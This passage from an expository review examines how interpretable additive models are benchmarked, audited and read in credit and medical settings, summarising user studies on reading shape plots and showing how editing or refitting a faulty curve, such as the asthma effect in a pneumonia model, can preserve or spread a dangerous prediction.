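| Model | Rank for AUC | AUC difference | Rank for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1.6 | +0.011 | 3.3 |
| Monotone GAM, one layer | 2.5 | – | 6.3 |
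| Boosted trees with monotone constraints | 2.9 | 0.000 | 3.2 |
| Monotone GAM, two layers | 5.3 | −0.008 | 4.9 |
| Logistic regression with no negative weights | 7.1 | −0.327 | 1.9 |

The monotone GAM ranked borrowers about as well as constrained boosted trees, and unconstrained trees were only slightly better. The GAM's poor calibration matters more to a lender that sets interest rates or reserves from the predicted probability of default.

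The logistic regression had the best calibration and by far the worst AUC. Both can occur together because a model that predicted the average default rate for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank anyone. The regression's low AUC is not a fair measure of real scorecards, because the researchers gave it raw inputs and no negative weights, so a higher income could never lower the predicted risk.

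Dervovic and colleagues also developed a way to express the finished curves in percentage points, after participants in their user study struggled with log-odds. They replace the S-shaped conversion from log-odds to probability with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which amounts to dividing every contribution by about 5.2. A contribution of 1.61 normally raises a 10% risk to 36% and a 25% risk to 63%. In the converted model, it adds 31 percentage points to both.

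Converting the one-layer monotone GAM lowered its AUC by only about 0.003, but the converted model had the worst calibration of all eight versions. The conversion also changed the starting risks, from 10% to about 8% and from 25% to about 29%. A bank could use the simpler curves to explain a decision, but it should be wary of using the converted probabilities to set a price.

Other bank research has focused on making additive networks easier to review. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2021) describes a neural additive model with pairwise terms. Sudjianto was then head of model risk at Wells Fargo. Training removes terms that contribute little and allows a heat map only if at least one of its inputs also has a curve. It also penalises overlap between heat maps and single curves, so more of an input's effect appears in its own graph. This should make a reviewer's work easier, but *GAMI-Net*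 proposes a way to build models and does not report faults that reviewers found.

### Auditing LendingClub from outside

LendingClub used to publish data on its past loans, including the grade it had given each borrower and whether the borrower repaid. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used these records to study the grades without having the formula behind them.

Researchers fitted one GAM to LendingClub's risk scores and another to the actual repayments, using the same inputs, then compared their curves. If the GAM for the scores added 0.4 to the risk of borrowers with a certain loan purpose, while the GAM for repayments added nothing, the lender would appear to treat these borrowers as riskier than they turned out to be. An auditor can look for such differences without access to the lender's program.

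The graphs match the auditors' two GAMs exactly, but the GAM for the scores is a stand-in for LendingClub's own model. It can differ from that model, as Rudin warns, especially if the lender used information missing from the public records. Tan and colleagues devised a statistical test for missing inputs. They applied it to another dataset, the public COMPAS records, and found that the records probably lacked information that COMPAS uses.

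Comparing scores with repayments can understate a lender's errors. A worse grade at LendingClub meant a higher interest rate, and higher payments make default more likely. If the lender had wrongly marked down a group of borrowers, the higher rates would have increased their defaults, making the two curves look more alike than they should.

Unlike the benchmark studies, this audit examined a score that a lender used on real borrowers. But outside auditors could not change the score, and although a gap between two curves is a reason to question the lender, it does not measure harm.

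### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The FICO data also track outcomes only from when an account opens. A model trained on such data may be wrong about applicants the lender used to refuse, who are often the people a new model is supposed to treat better.

Suppose loan officers approved most applicants with a steady job, but approved those who had started a job within the past year only after seeing other evidence, such as savings. The officers never entered this evidence in the records.

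| Time in current job | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among those approved | Defaults if everyone had been approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year | 1,000 | 200 | 5% | 20% |
| Longer | 1,000 | 900 | 8% | 9% |

A model trained on the approved loans would learn that a new job lowers the log-odds of default by 0.50, although among all applicants a new job raises them by 0.93. If the lender replaced its officers with this model, it would approve many people who could not repay, and they could end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

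The officers' extra checks hid this risk, just as intensive care hid the asthmatics' risk. A reviewer might notice the error because the curve slopes the wrong way, but the error would have been less obvious if the checks had been weaker.

If the officers had used only inputs that the model also has, borrowers and refused applicants with the same values would carry the same risk. The problem would then be gaps in the data. Where a lender had refused everyone below a certain income, the program would have no outcomes for that range and would have to extend the curve from higher incomes. If the extended curve overestimates their risk, the lender keeps refusing these people and never gets the data that would correct the curve.

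A histogram of borrowers, plotted below the curve, would show such a gap but not how selective the lender had been elsewhere. Adding a second histogram, of all applicants, would help. In the example above, a reviewer would see that that part of the curve is based on only 200 of the 1,000 people with new jobs.

Lenders can also estimate statistically whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference, but they cannot check the estimates against their own data. Credit records from other lenders are better evidence for applicants who borrowed elsewhere. The most direct test is for lenders to approve a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse. Some of these loans will fail, which costs the lender money and may harm the borrowers.

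### When postcode carries the effect of race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other traits. A credit model therefore normally has no race curve to inspect, but other inputs can produce much the same result as using race.

Suppose two postcodes are of equal size. Group A makes up 80% of the southern one and 20% of the northern one, and group B makes up the rest. The model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default in the south and subtracts 0.5 in the north. The average contribution of postcode is then +0.3 for group A and −0.3 for group B. With all other inputs equal, this gap of 0.6 gives a typical member of group A about 80% higher predicted odds of default. If the developers added race as an input, its curve could be flat because postcode already accounts for the difference. One of the COMPAS models also had a flat race curve.

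The additive form helps an analyst trace such a gap. The difference between two groups' average log-odds equals the sum of the differences for each term:

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \sum_j \left(\bar{f}_{j,A} - \bar{f}_{j,B}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}_A$ is the average total for group A and $\bar{f}_{j,A}$ is the average contribution of term $j$ in that group. A reviewer can rank the terms by their share of the gap and examine the largest first. If postcode and income overlap, how the gap is divided between them still depends on the fitting algorithm.

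This check also requires data on race. Regulation B restricts collecting it outside mortgages, so many lenders can only estimate race from names and addresses. The calculation cannot determine whether the lender should remove the postcode curve. The curve might reflect a factory closure that makes default more likely, or past lending practices that left one neighbourhood with worse credit.

Federal rules now give lenders less reason to investigate. Until July 2026, Regulation B supported disparate-impact claims, which challenge policies that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group without sufficient business justification. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB removed this "effects test" and now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such claims. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports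 that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the rule.

The change could still be reversed. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in October to overturn it, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second challenge. States can also set their own rules. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down one such rule.

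### Why a caught fault might stay private

Lending has no widely known counterpart to the asthma rule. The benchmark studies compare methods on old data, and the LendingClub audit came from outside the company, so neither shows that inspection has protected any borrowers.

A lack of published successes is weak evidence that inspection fails, because banks have little reason to publish them. If a reviewer rejects a faulty curve before launch, the only record may be an internal memo. Publishing it could reveal to competitors how the bank scores people and give plaintiffs evidence if an earlier version of the model had the same fault. Bank examiners must also keep most of what they find confidential.

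Reviewers may never see some faults. Coarse ranges and monotone constraints remove many odd dips while developers are still building the model. Reviewers may also have no curves to inspect, since the Federal Reserve guidance notes that companies selling models to banks may not hand over the code, data or method.

The Münster team reported how many terms it read, how many it flagged and removed, and how long the work took. A bank could publish similar figures, and report what happened to the applicants it refused, without exposing its customers or its formula. This would be far better evidence than another comparison of AUC.

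## How well people read shape plots

The asthma rule, the heart rates of zero and the outdated blood-clotting test are all faults that somebody noticed. Such cases cannot show how often readers notice faults, because case reports give the number of faults found but not the number present. A team that reports three faulty curves may have found all of them, or three out of thirty. Published cases also over-represent successes, since a team that read every curve and overlooked the dangerous one would have nothing to report. Chen and colleagues learned that they had missed the spike in the heart rate curve only because their program flagged it.

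A planted-fault test measures how well people spot faults in shape plots. Researchers put known faults into the data, train a model on it, show people the plots and count how many notice each fault. Ideally, the test also includes plots without faults, because otherwise a reader who objected to every plot would get a perfect score.

### What data scientists missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, ran such a test with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They added common data problems to the Adult dataset of 1994 incomes. Six participants, chosen at random, received the graphs of a GAM fitted with InterpretML. The other five received plots from SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide each prediction of a finished model among its inputs. The SHAP plots were for an ordinary boosted-tree model about as accurate as the GAM.

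Everyone had a printed tutorial and could explore the data freely. The researchers then asked ten questions, six of which pointed towards the problems. They were lenient in counting any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for further tests as noticing the problem.

| Problem | How it appeared in the test | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Imputed ages | 10% of the people earning over $50,000 had their age replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
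| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education appeared twice, once as a category and once as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Weekly working hours came in four broad ranges, such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
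| Too few examples | A question asked for ways to improve the model based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The question about 1994 nearly reveals its answer. The top four problems are a better test of inspection because participants had to find them in the data or the plots. The 11 participants noticed these problems in 11 of 44 possible cases (25%).

The imputed ages created a fault like the one behind the drop in the PF ratio curve. The researchers replaced ages only for high earners, which caused a spike in the predictions at 38. One GAM reader accepted the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

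The paper does not give separate counts for the two tools, but the totals limit how well the GAM readers can have done. Even if everyone who noticed a problem was using the GAM, two of the six GAM readers missed the imputed ages, three missed the redundant inputs and five missed the duplicate categories. The numbers are too small to give a precise rate, since four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 69%.

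The test was easier than a real review in one way, because a question directed participants to the age curve, whereas a reviewer at a bank would have to find it among dozens. But most participants did not know the dataset, and nothing depended on their answers, so someone who works with the same records every day might do better.

### Plots that made no sense

Then, in an online survey, the researchers showed plots from the same models to 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

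GAM readers answered more factual questions about the plots correctly than SHAP readers did, were more confident that they understood the plots, and found the task less demanding. Among people who saw rearranged plots, those with the GAM also had less confidence in the model. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, likewise found that practitioners could make better use of additive explanations than of alternatives such as large decision trees, which overwhelmed them. So there is reasonable evidence that shape plots are easier to read than some other explanations.

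Despite these doubts, few people in any group mentioned a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use, and ratings did not differ significantly between the real and the rearranged plots. One person with four years of experience saw rearranged GAM plots and reported no "red flags", while another with only two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

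Kaur and colleagues also asked participants what the axes meant. For the shape plots and their SHAP equivalents, only 1.9% accurately explained the vertical axis, 7.5% partly explained it, 43% just repeated its title, and 47.6% did not understand it. Many participants mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual outcome. The test was demanding because it required putting log-odds into words. Readers can notice a spike without knowing its units, but they will struggle to judge whether it matters if they mistake a contribution for a prediction.

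### Less time and fewer correct answers

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, later tested whether people do better with ready-made plots than without them. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and divided 119 practitioners among five set-ups. All the participants worked with the census data, including the imputed ages and the redundant education input. The control group had a boosted-tree model without ready-made explanations, so they had to find or write code for any plots they wanted.

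Participants answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income. Some wrong options were plausible because they looked right at a quick glance at the chart or matched common beliefs about income. The last three columns of the table give shares of all answers, calculated from the published counts and accuracy scores.

| Set-up | People | Average time (minutes) | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Other wrong answers |
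|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made plots | 25 | 19.7 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| EBM graphs | 24 | 3.9 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Interactive dashboard for an EBM | 22 | 3.3 | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| Interactive dashboard with SHAP | 23 | 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 17% |

The paper's main result is that people with static plots spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate. The time figure fits the EBM group, but the 17% matches the SHAP group and is a difference in percentage points. EBM readers scored 15 percentage points below the control group, answering about 2.2 of the five questions correctly instead of three.

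Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, the habit of stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. The high share of plausible but wrong answers among EBM readers supports that explanation. The interactive dashboards were meant to make people think more carefully, but they took more effort than the static plots and did not improve accuracy.

People in the control group could make their own plots, with help from optional hints, so the experiment compares being given plots with having to make them. It does not show that people are better off without shape plots. The researchers also wrote some wrong options to match what the charts appeared to show, and these would mainly have tempted people who had the charts in front of them. That may have widened the gap between the groups.

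The accuracy score also does not measure how many people found the planted faults. Participants separately rated how likely the data was to contain such errors. Those who suspected errors tended to answer more questions correctly (correlation 0.30), while those who were more confident in their answers tended to do worse (correlation −0.25). Both relationships are weak, and scepticism may result from reading the plots carefully rather than cause it.

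### Twelve doctors and eight plots

Doctors may be better placed than data scientists to judge a medical curve. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested twelve doctors at the University Hospital Münster. The doctors watched a ten-minute video and then examined four single-input curves and four heat maps from a model of deaths in intensive care. The researchers chose half of the plots to agree with medical knowledge and half to contradict it.

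The doctors read values from the plots correctly 91% of the time. They also judged 30 yes-or-no statements about the plots, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30, and got 83% right. Guessing would give 50%, so this is about the score they would get if they knew the answer two-thirds of the time and guessed otherwise. Specialists scored 89% and junior doctors 78%. On average, the doctors felt certain that they understood the plots.

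For each plot, the doctors also had to decide whether to include it in the model. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often two doctors disagreed about the same plot, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all the answers at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The result was 0.01, so the doctors disagreed about 99% as often as they would have by chance.

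If every doctor had kept the four plots that followed medical knowledge and rejected the other four, alpha would have been 1. The doctors could mostly describe what a plot showed, but as a group they did not separate these two sets of plots.

Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question was so open-ended. Some doctors kept most of the plots and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only the plots that matched their medical knowledge. Both positions are defensible. A pattern that contradicts medical knowledge can still improve predictions, as the asthma effect would for an insurer. But if a hospital had asked one of these doctors to approve its model, the result would have depended heavily on which doctor it asked.

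Doctors can agree much more about whether they find an explanation useful. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated the usefulness of four kinds of explanation for a model's predictions, with an alpha of 0.71. They gave the overall SHAP plot 4.5 out of 5. The two alphas are not directly comparable because the doctors and plots were different. A high usefulness rating also doesn't show that doctors agree about what to do with a particular curve.

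Other recent studies also provide little evidence about how often people catch faults. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) measured usability and satisfaction after 20 people generated and interpreted several explanations, including partial dependence plots, which show how a trained model's average prediction changes with one input. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard of SHAP plots, but only five of the ten participants completed the study properly, too few to estimate a detection rate.

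### Log-odds and jagged curves

Some of the difficulty comes from the scale. Dervovic and colleagues tested AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan on models with only two inputs and a constant. They showed each participant the weights, an example and the model's output for it, then changed one input and asked which way the output would move and by roughly how much. Participants did this for logistic regressions and for the straight-line versions that the team proposes as a remedy.

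Of the 36 people in the analysis, most could tell the direction of the change with both logistic regression and the straight-line models. For the size of the change, the most common answer with logistic regression was "don't know", followed by a wrong answer, while most answers with the straight-line models were correct. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 23 to 50 percentage points. Most participants still found neither kind of model easier to use.

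The test put logistic regression at a disadvantage because nobody told the participants what kind of model they were looking at. They had to infer its behaviour from a few training examples, and a straight line is much easier to guess than an S-shaped curve. By contrast, a doctor who knows that a graph uses log-odds could look up the conversion. The study also used only straight-line effects, so it did not test whether people could read a curve with jumps.

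The remedy has a serious drawback for models of rare outcomes. It changes any predicted risk below about 7% to exactly 0%, and any above 93% to 100%. On the LendingClub data, this happened to around 80% of predictions. The pneumonia project aimed to find patients with a risk of about 1%, but a converted model would show 0% both for them and for patients with a risk of 6%. A safer option would be to leave the model unchanged and have the software display the change in percentage points for the individual patient.

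Jagged curves are harder to read too. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) recruited 83 people online and excluded the 26 who did not correctly answer all five questions about ordinary line graphs. The remaining 57 rated how much mental effort different shape plots required. The number of peaks and troughs in a curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in the plots' average ratings.

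The researchers had removed the labels from the plots, so the ratings reflect the effort of following a line rather than understanding what it means. Smoother curves would be easier to follow, but they could also hide a fault from even a perfect reader, as happened when Chang and colleagues fitted splines to the PF ratio.

### Language models as readers

Language models are an obvious candidate for reading a model with thousands of terms, because fatigue doesn't affect them after fifty graphs. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested this with two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They converted each EBM graph into a text list of intervals and their values, and asked questions about one graph at a time. The whole pneumonia model would not have fitted into GPT-4's input.

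| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, although most of the 9 were close to doing so. Ordinary software can do all three tasks without error, so they only test whether the model can read the graph at all. Both models are long out of date, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes.

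Deciding whether a curve is suspicious is harder to automate. The researchers asked GPT-4 to look for surprising patterns in the pneumonia model's creatinine curve. It pointed out that the risk of death fell at high levels, although high creatinine usually means a patient is more seriously ill. It suggested that such patients might be too few or might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful.

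The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 was describing the graph or repeating what it knew about the subject. They swapped the values for men and women in a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. Its response was more critical than those of many people who saw the rearranged plots in the 2020 survey.

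These are individual examples, however, so they do not give a detection rate. In the creatinine example, the model was asked for something surprising, and a language model might find something surprising in a sound curve as well. Bordt and colleagues recommend treating such answers as hypotheses for human experts to check. If the model flags hundreds of curves, each with a plausible explanation, the experts have the same problem as before. A useful test would be to give a current model a mixture of sound and faulty graphs, without saying which inputs to suspect, and count the faults it misses and the false alarms.

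### Training, histograms and agreed criteria

Supporters of inspection can reply that most of these readers had little preparation. More experience seems to help somewhat. In the 2020 survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience only made people slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that a quick look at the chart suggested, and did not stop them from settling for plausible answers.

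Short tutorials are not enough, since participants in the survey had one and still could not explain the vertical axis. Researchers can test whether people understand the plots before relying on their judgement. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes an educational video for a study of prostate cancer models, followed by ten questions, most of them about reading a SHAP bar plot or understanding the task. Such a test can screen out people who misread the plots, but it would not have resolved the disagreement among the twelve doctors, who read most of their plots correctly.

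Histograms might have helped those doctors. Hegselmann and colleagues left out histograms and confidence intervals to keep the test simple. Five of the written comments were complaints about strange behaviour at very high or low values, where there may have been few patients. The later Münster team used histograms to find its most convincing fault, but no experiment described here compares readers with and without them.

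A fixed procedure for reading plots could also direct attention to the right places. The rule in *SeqMaestro* is to find where each curve changes, then check how many training examples support the change. This would catch a drop based on three patients. It would help less with a spike caused by imputed values, because many people support the spike and the problem is that imputation put them there.

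Agreed criteria address the disagreement more directly, because the twelve doctors applied different standards. The later Münster team worked from a list of four problems, but its members decided together, so nobody knows whether a second team with the same list would have removed the same curves. A hospital could test this by giving two teams the same list and the same plots, some with planted faults, and comparing their decisions before the teams confer.

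## What happens when a faulty curve is edited

A reviewer who finds a faulty curve still has to decide what the model should predict instead. One common repair removes the graph where the fault was visible but leaves the dangerous prediction in place.

### Four repairs

Deleting a term sets its curve to zero and leaves every other curve unchanged. InterpretML has one function that removes a single term and another that removes an input along with every pairwise term that uses it. If a model has both an asthma curve and a pairwise term for asthma and age, deleting only the curve leaves part of the asthma effect in the predictions.

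An analyst can redraw part of a curve, for example to give patients over 100 the same value as slightly younger ones, or to make asthma raise the predicted risk. Only patients in the redrawn range get new predictions. But the analyst has to choose the new height, and the records may contain nothing to base it on.

An analyst can also force a finished curve to only rise or only fall. The usual method, isotonic regression, finds the closest curve that never reverses direction, giving more weight to steps with more patients. Suppose four neighbouring steps have heights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, with 300 patients in the second and 100 in the third. The method sets the two steps that are out of order to their weighted average, 0.35. This raises the predicted risk for the 100 patients in the dip, as intended, but lowers it for the 300 beside them. If treatment caused the dip, 0.4 was probably the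 better value for those 300, and raising only the third step to 0.4 would be safer.

Lenders often impose such a constraint during training instead. In the discussion *Monotone models*, a user named Garve asked InterpretML's developers for this option, objecting that a later edit "only alters what the model is actually saying". Caruana replied that the constraint can fail if the model has a second copy of the input. If the age curve may only rise, for example, the program can put the drop after 100 into the curve for birth year. He agreed that constraints during training work best when every input needs one, since the program then has no unconstrained copy to use. The developers now recommend editing after training unless the user is certain that the true relationship only rises or falls, as in some physical systems.

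The fourth repair is to drop the input from the data and fit the model again. Refitting can bring the fault back, even though this repair looks the most thorough.

### Asthma and the inhaler

Suppose a model contributes −0.4 for asthma and −0.2 for an inhaler prescription, each compared with patients without it. Nearly all asthmatics have the prescription, and few other patients do. The table shows the predicted risk of death for an asthmatic with an inhaler whose other terms give a risk of 10%. With ordinary care, 20% of such patients would die. The numbers are invented and leave out the small shifts caused by centring.

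| Repair | Asthma curve | Inhaler curve | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | −0.2 | 5.7% |
| Delete the asthma term | removed | −0.2 | 8.3% |
| Delete both terms | removed | removed | 10% |
| Redraw asthma at +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.2 | 20% |
| Drop the asthma column and refit | none | about −0.6 | about 5.7% |

The refitted model no longer includes asthma as a variable, but patients with inhalers still die less often in the data. Refitting therefore moves the whole effect to the inhaler curve, and the prediction returns to where it started. The asthma graph that alarmed the doctors is gone, and a reviewer may well accept the inhaler curve in its place, because it seems plausible that patients prescribed lung medication do better.

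Refitting can also spread the error to other patients. If only 80% of the patients with inhalers have asthma, the new inhaler curve moves to about −0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.52. The 20% without asthma previously had 0.2 subtracted from their log-odds and now have 0.52 subtracted.

Deleting the asthma term is better, but how much better depends on how the algorithm split the effect between asthma and the inhaler. Because of concurvity, another run might have given asthma −0.1 and the inhaler −0.5, and deleting the asthma term would then remove only a sixth of the effect. After any repair, a reviewer should look at the asthma graph and also compare the total contribution for asthmatics with the total for other patients.

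Retraining the model without asthmatics would leave the inhaler term at about −0.2, estimated from the few other patients who have an inhaler. Caruana and colleagues also mention recording every asthmatic as having died, to reflect the intensive care they needed, though this treats needing such care as equivalent to dying.

Caruana advises developers to keep suspect inputs during training, let the model become as biased as it can, and then delete or edit the terms for those inputs. Tan and colleagues, who audited LendingClub's grades, explain that leaving a protected input such as race out of training spreads its bias among the correlated inputs, where it is harder to detect or correct.

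### Deleting compared with refitting

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) compares the two repairs on simulated salaries and on the Adult census data. In the simulation, men worked 40 hours a week on average and women worked 30. Everyone earned 1 unit per weekly hour, and men received 20 more for being men. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright think a fair model should keep the gap of 10 that comes from hours and remove the other 20. The table shows the median difference between the predictions for men and women.

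| Data | Full model | Refitted without sex | Terms involving sex removed after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated salaries | 29.79 | 29.79 | 10.57 |
| Adult | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the simulation, refitting achieved nothing because working hours revealed a person's sex. On the Adult data, it removed almost half the gap. However, *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that dropping the gender column from the same dataset hardly changed accuracy or disparate impact, which compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction. The results may differ partly because the measures do. A developer has to measure how much of an effect refitting removes rather than assume it.

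*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) proposes a similar repair for any model. The developer trains on all inputs, then gives everyone the same value for the sensitive input and adjusts the cut-off. In a GAM without pairwise terms, the sensitive input then adds the same constant to everyone's total, so the ranking is the same as if its curve had been deleted.

Removing the terms gives the right answer only under an assumption about causes. Hiabu and colleagues assume that sex can influence working hours but not the reverse, and they want to keep the effect of hours. In the asthma example, the −0.2 that remains on the inhaler may itself result from good treatment. In that case, deletion would fully repair the salary model but only partly repair the pneumonia model.

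### GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a browser tool for editing additive models. Users select part of a curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it to match a neighbouring value, force it to rise or fall, or set it to zero. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected range, or for a group such as women. It also lists the inputs on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. The tool logs each edit with a note, and users can undo any edit but must confirm them all before saving.

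Two physicians on the research team used it to edit two models. One model, trained on the records of 26,564 young patients, predicted whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked, so treatment came too late to be included in the model. The team levelled the dip because it could make a sick child look healthier.

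The team was more careful with the breathing-rate curve. A straight line would have removed a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need sepsis treatment, so they kept the plateau and smoothed only the small reversals. They raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings were probably errors, because they preferred false alarms to missed cases.

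In the pneumonia model, the team levelled the drop in risk after age 100. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, and the edited model wrongly predicted death for two more of them, lowering accuracy by 0.0004 (2/5,000). The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The team then deleted the asthma effect, but acknowledged that asthmatics might need to be assigned a higher risk than average and that only further experiments could settle this.

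Seven data scientists tested the tool on a LendingClub model in sessions of about an hour. They rated its ease of use 6.1 out of 7 on average, and all seven gave it full marks for enjoyment. These ratings don't measure whether their edits were right. The participants were volunteers recruited through InterpretML's message board, so they probably liked such models already.

Participants disagreed about whether to edit the debt curve. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, perhaps because such people have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one to make it monotone and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts before making such an edit in practice.

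### Why held-out accuracy misjudges a repair

Developers normally check a change on held-out records. If the patients in those records received the same care as the training patients, as in the Münster inspection, a correct edit can lower the model's score. The next table uses the invented asthmatics from the inhaler example. Only 5.7% of them died in the records, because they received intensive care. A lower loss means better predictions.

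| Model | Predicted risk | Loss on held-out records (5.7% die) | Loss with ordinary care (20% die) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.7% | 0.220 | 0.619 |
| Asthma term deleted | 8.3% | 0.225 | 0.567 |
| Both terms deleted | 10% | 0.232 | 0.545 |
| Asthma redrawn at +1.0 | 20% | 0.301 | 0.500 |

Ranking the four models by their scores on the held-out records puts them in exactly the wrong order for a doctor deciding whom to send home, with the correct edit last. A developer who kept only edits that improved the score would reject all three repairs.

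Newer records from the same hospital may not help. Lengerich and colleagues found the fall in risk at high sodium levels in databases spanning three decades, and write that any accurate model trained on them has learned it.

Accuracy is still useful because a large drop can reveal that someone has accidentally deleted a valuable curve. Wang and colleagues display it for this purpose but call it a secondary metric. They argue that developers should judge an edited model by how it performs in its intended use.

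### Evidence that could judge a repair

Outcomes under a different treatment policy would be a better test. If some hospitals gave asthmatics with pneumonia ordinary care, a developer could compare those patients' death rate with the edited model's prediction. The patients would have to be similarly ill, because a hospital might reserve ordinary care for its mildest cases.

In causal analysis, analysts try to make this comparison within existing records by matching treated and untreated patients on everything that influenced the choice of treatment. This requires good treatment records and some asthmatics who did not get intensive care. If every asthmatic got it, the records contain no outcomes for asthmatics under ordinary care, and the analyst can only guess what those would have been. Caruana and colleagues describe causal analysis as potentially very useful but difficult.

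A trial would give the strongest evidence. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care is usually unethical, and few hospitals would randomly send asthma patients home to test a curve. A hospital could instead randomly assign some wards to use the edited model alongside normal judgement, and compare their deaths and admissions with those in the other wards. This would test whether the edited model helps overall, but not whether each edit was correct.

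Monitoring the edited model's performance alone could be misleading. If it correctly predicts that a patient with asthma is at high risk, the doctor may order intensive care and the patient may survive. The prediction would then look wrong in the new records, and retraining on them could bring the old curve back. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time. Such a study would need to record both what doctors did after each prediction and what happened to the child.

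### Right for an insurer, wrong for a doctor

Caruana argues that whether a model is correct depends on its use, so an insurer should keep the asthma effect. For 1,000 of the invented asthmatics, the unedited model predicts about 57 deaths, which is right under the care they normally get. The model with the redrawn curve predicts about 200, so an insurer using it would set aside far too much money.

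A doctor considering sending these patients home needs the figure of 200. The insurer and the doctor need predictions for the same people under different care, so no single asthma curve can provide both. The insurer's forecast also holds only while care stays the same. If hospitals used the unedited model to send asthmatics home, more of them would die and the forecast would be wrong too.

An organisation may therefore need to keep both versions and label each with the decision it supports. Whether a cautious edit raises or lowers predicted risk also depends on the decision. Wang and colleagues raised predicted risks in the sepsis model because a missed case could kill a child, but say they might lower them in a model for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false positives much riskier.

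### When experts write in their own errors

One of the seven data scientists raised the main objection: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Medical knowledge can be wrong, and a model's unexpected findings are useful only if experts don't erase them. The GAM Changer team acknowledged, before levelling the curve, that people over 100 might really recover better than expected, perhaps because of their genes. The twelve Münster doctors could not agree on which plots to keep, so they would have produced very different edited models.

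Supporters of editing can reply that developers already shape their models in less visible ways. Most participants in the study fixed odd patterns by changing the inputs. One removed inputs whose curves looked wrong, and another retrained with different settings until the model learned the expected trends. The second participant considered retraining more "objective" than editing, but choosing a model because it matches the developer's expectations also builds those beliefs into the result. GAM Changer at least records the edits, and one participant thought the log would help auditors.

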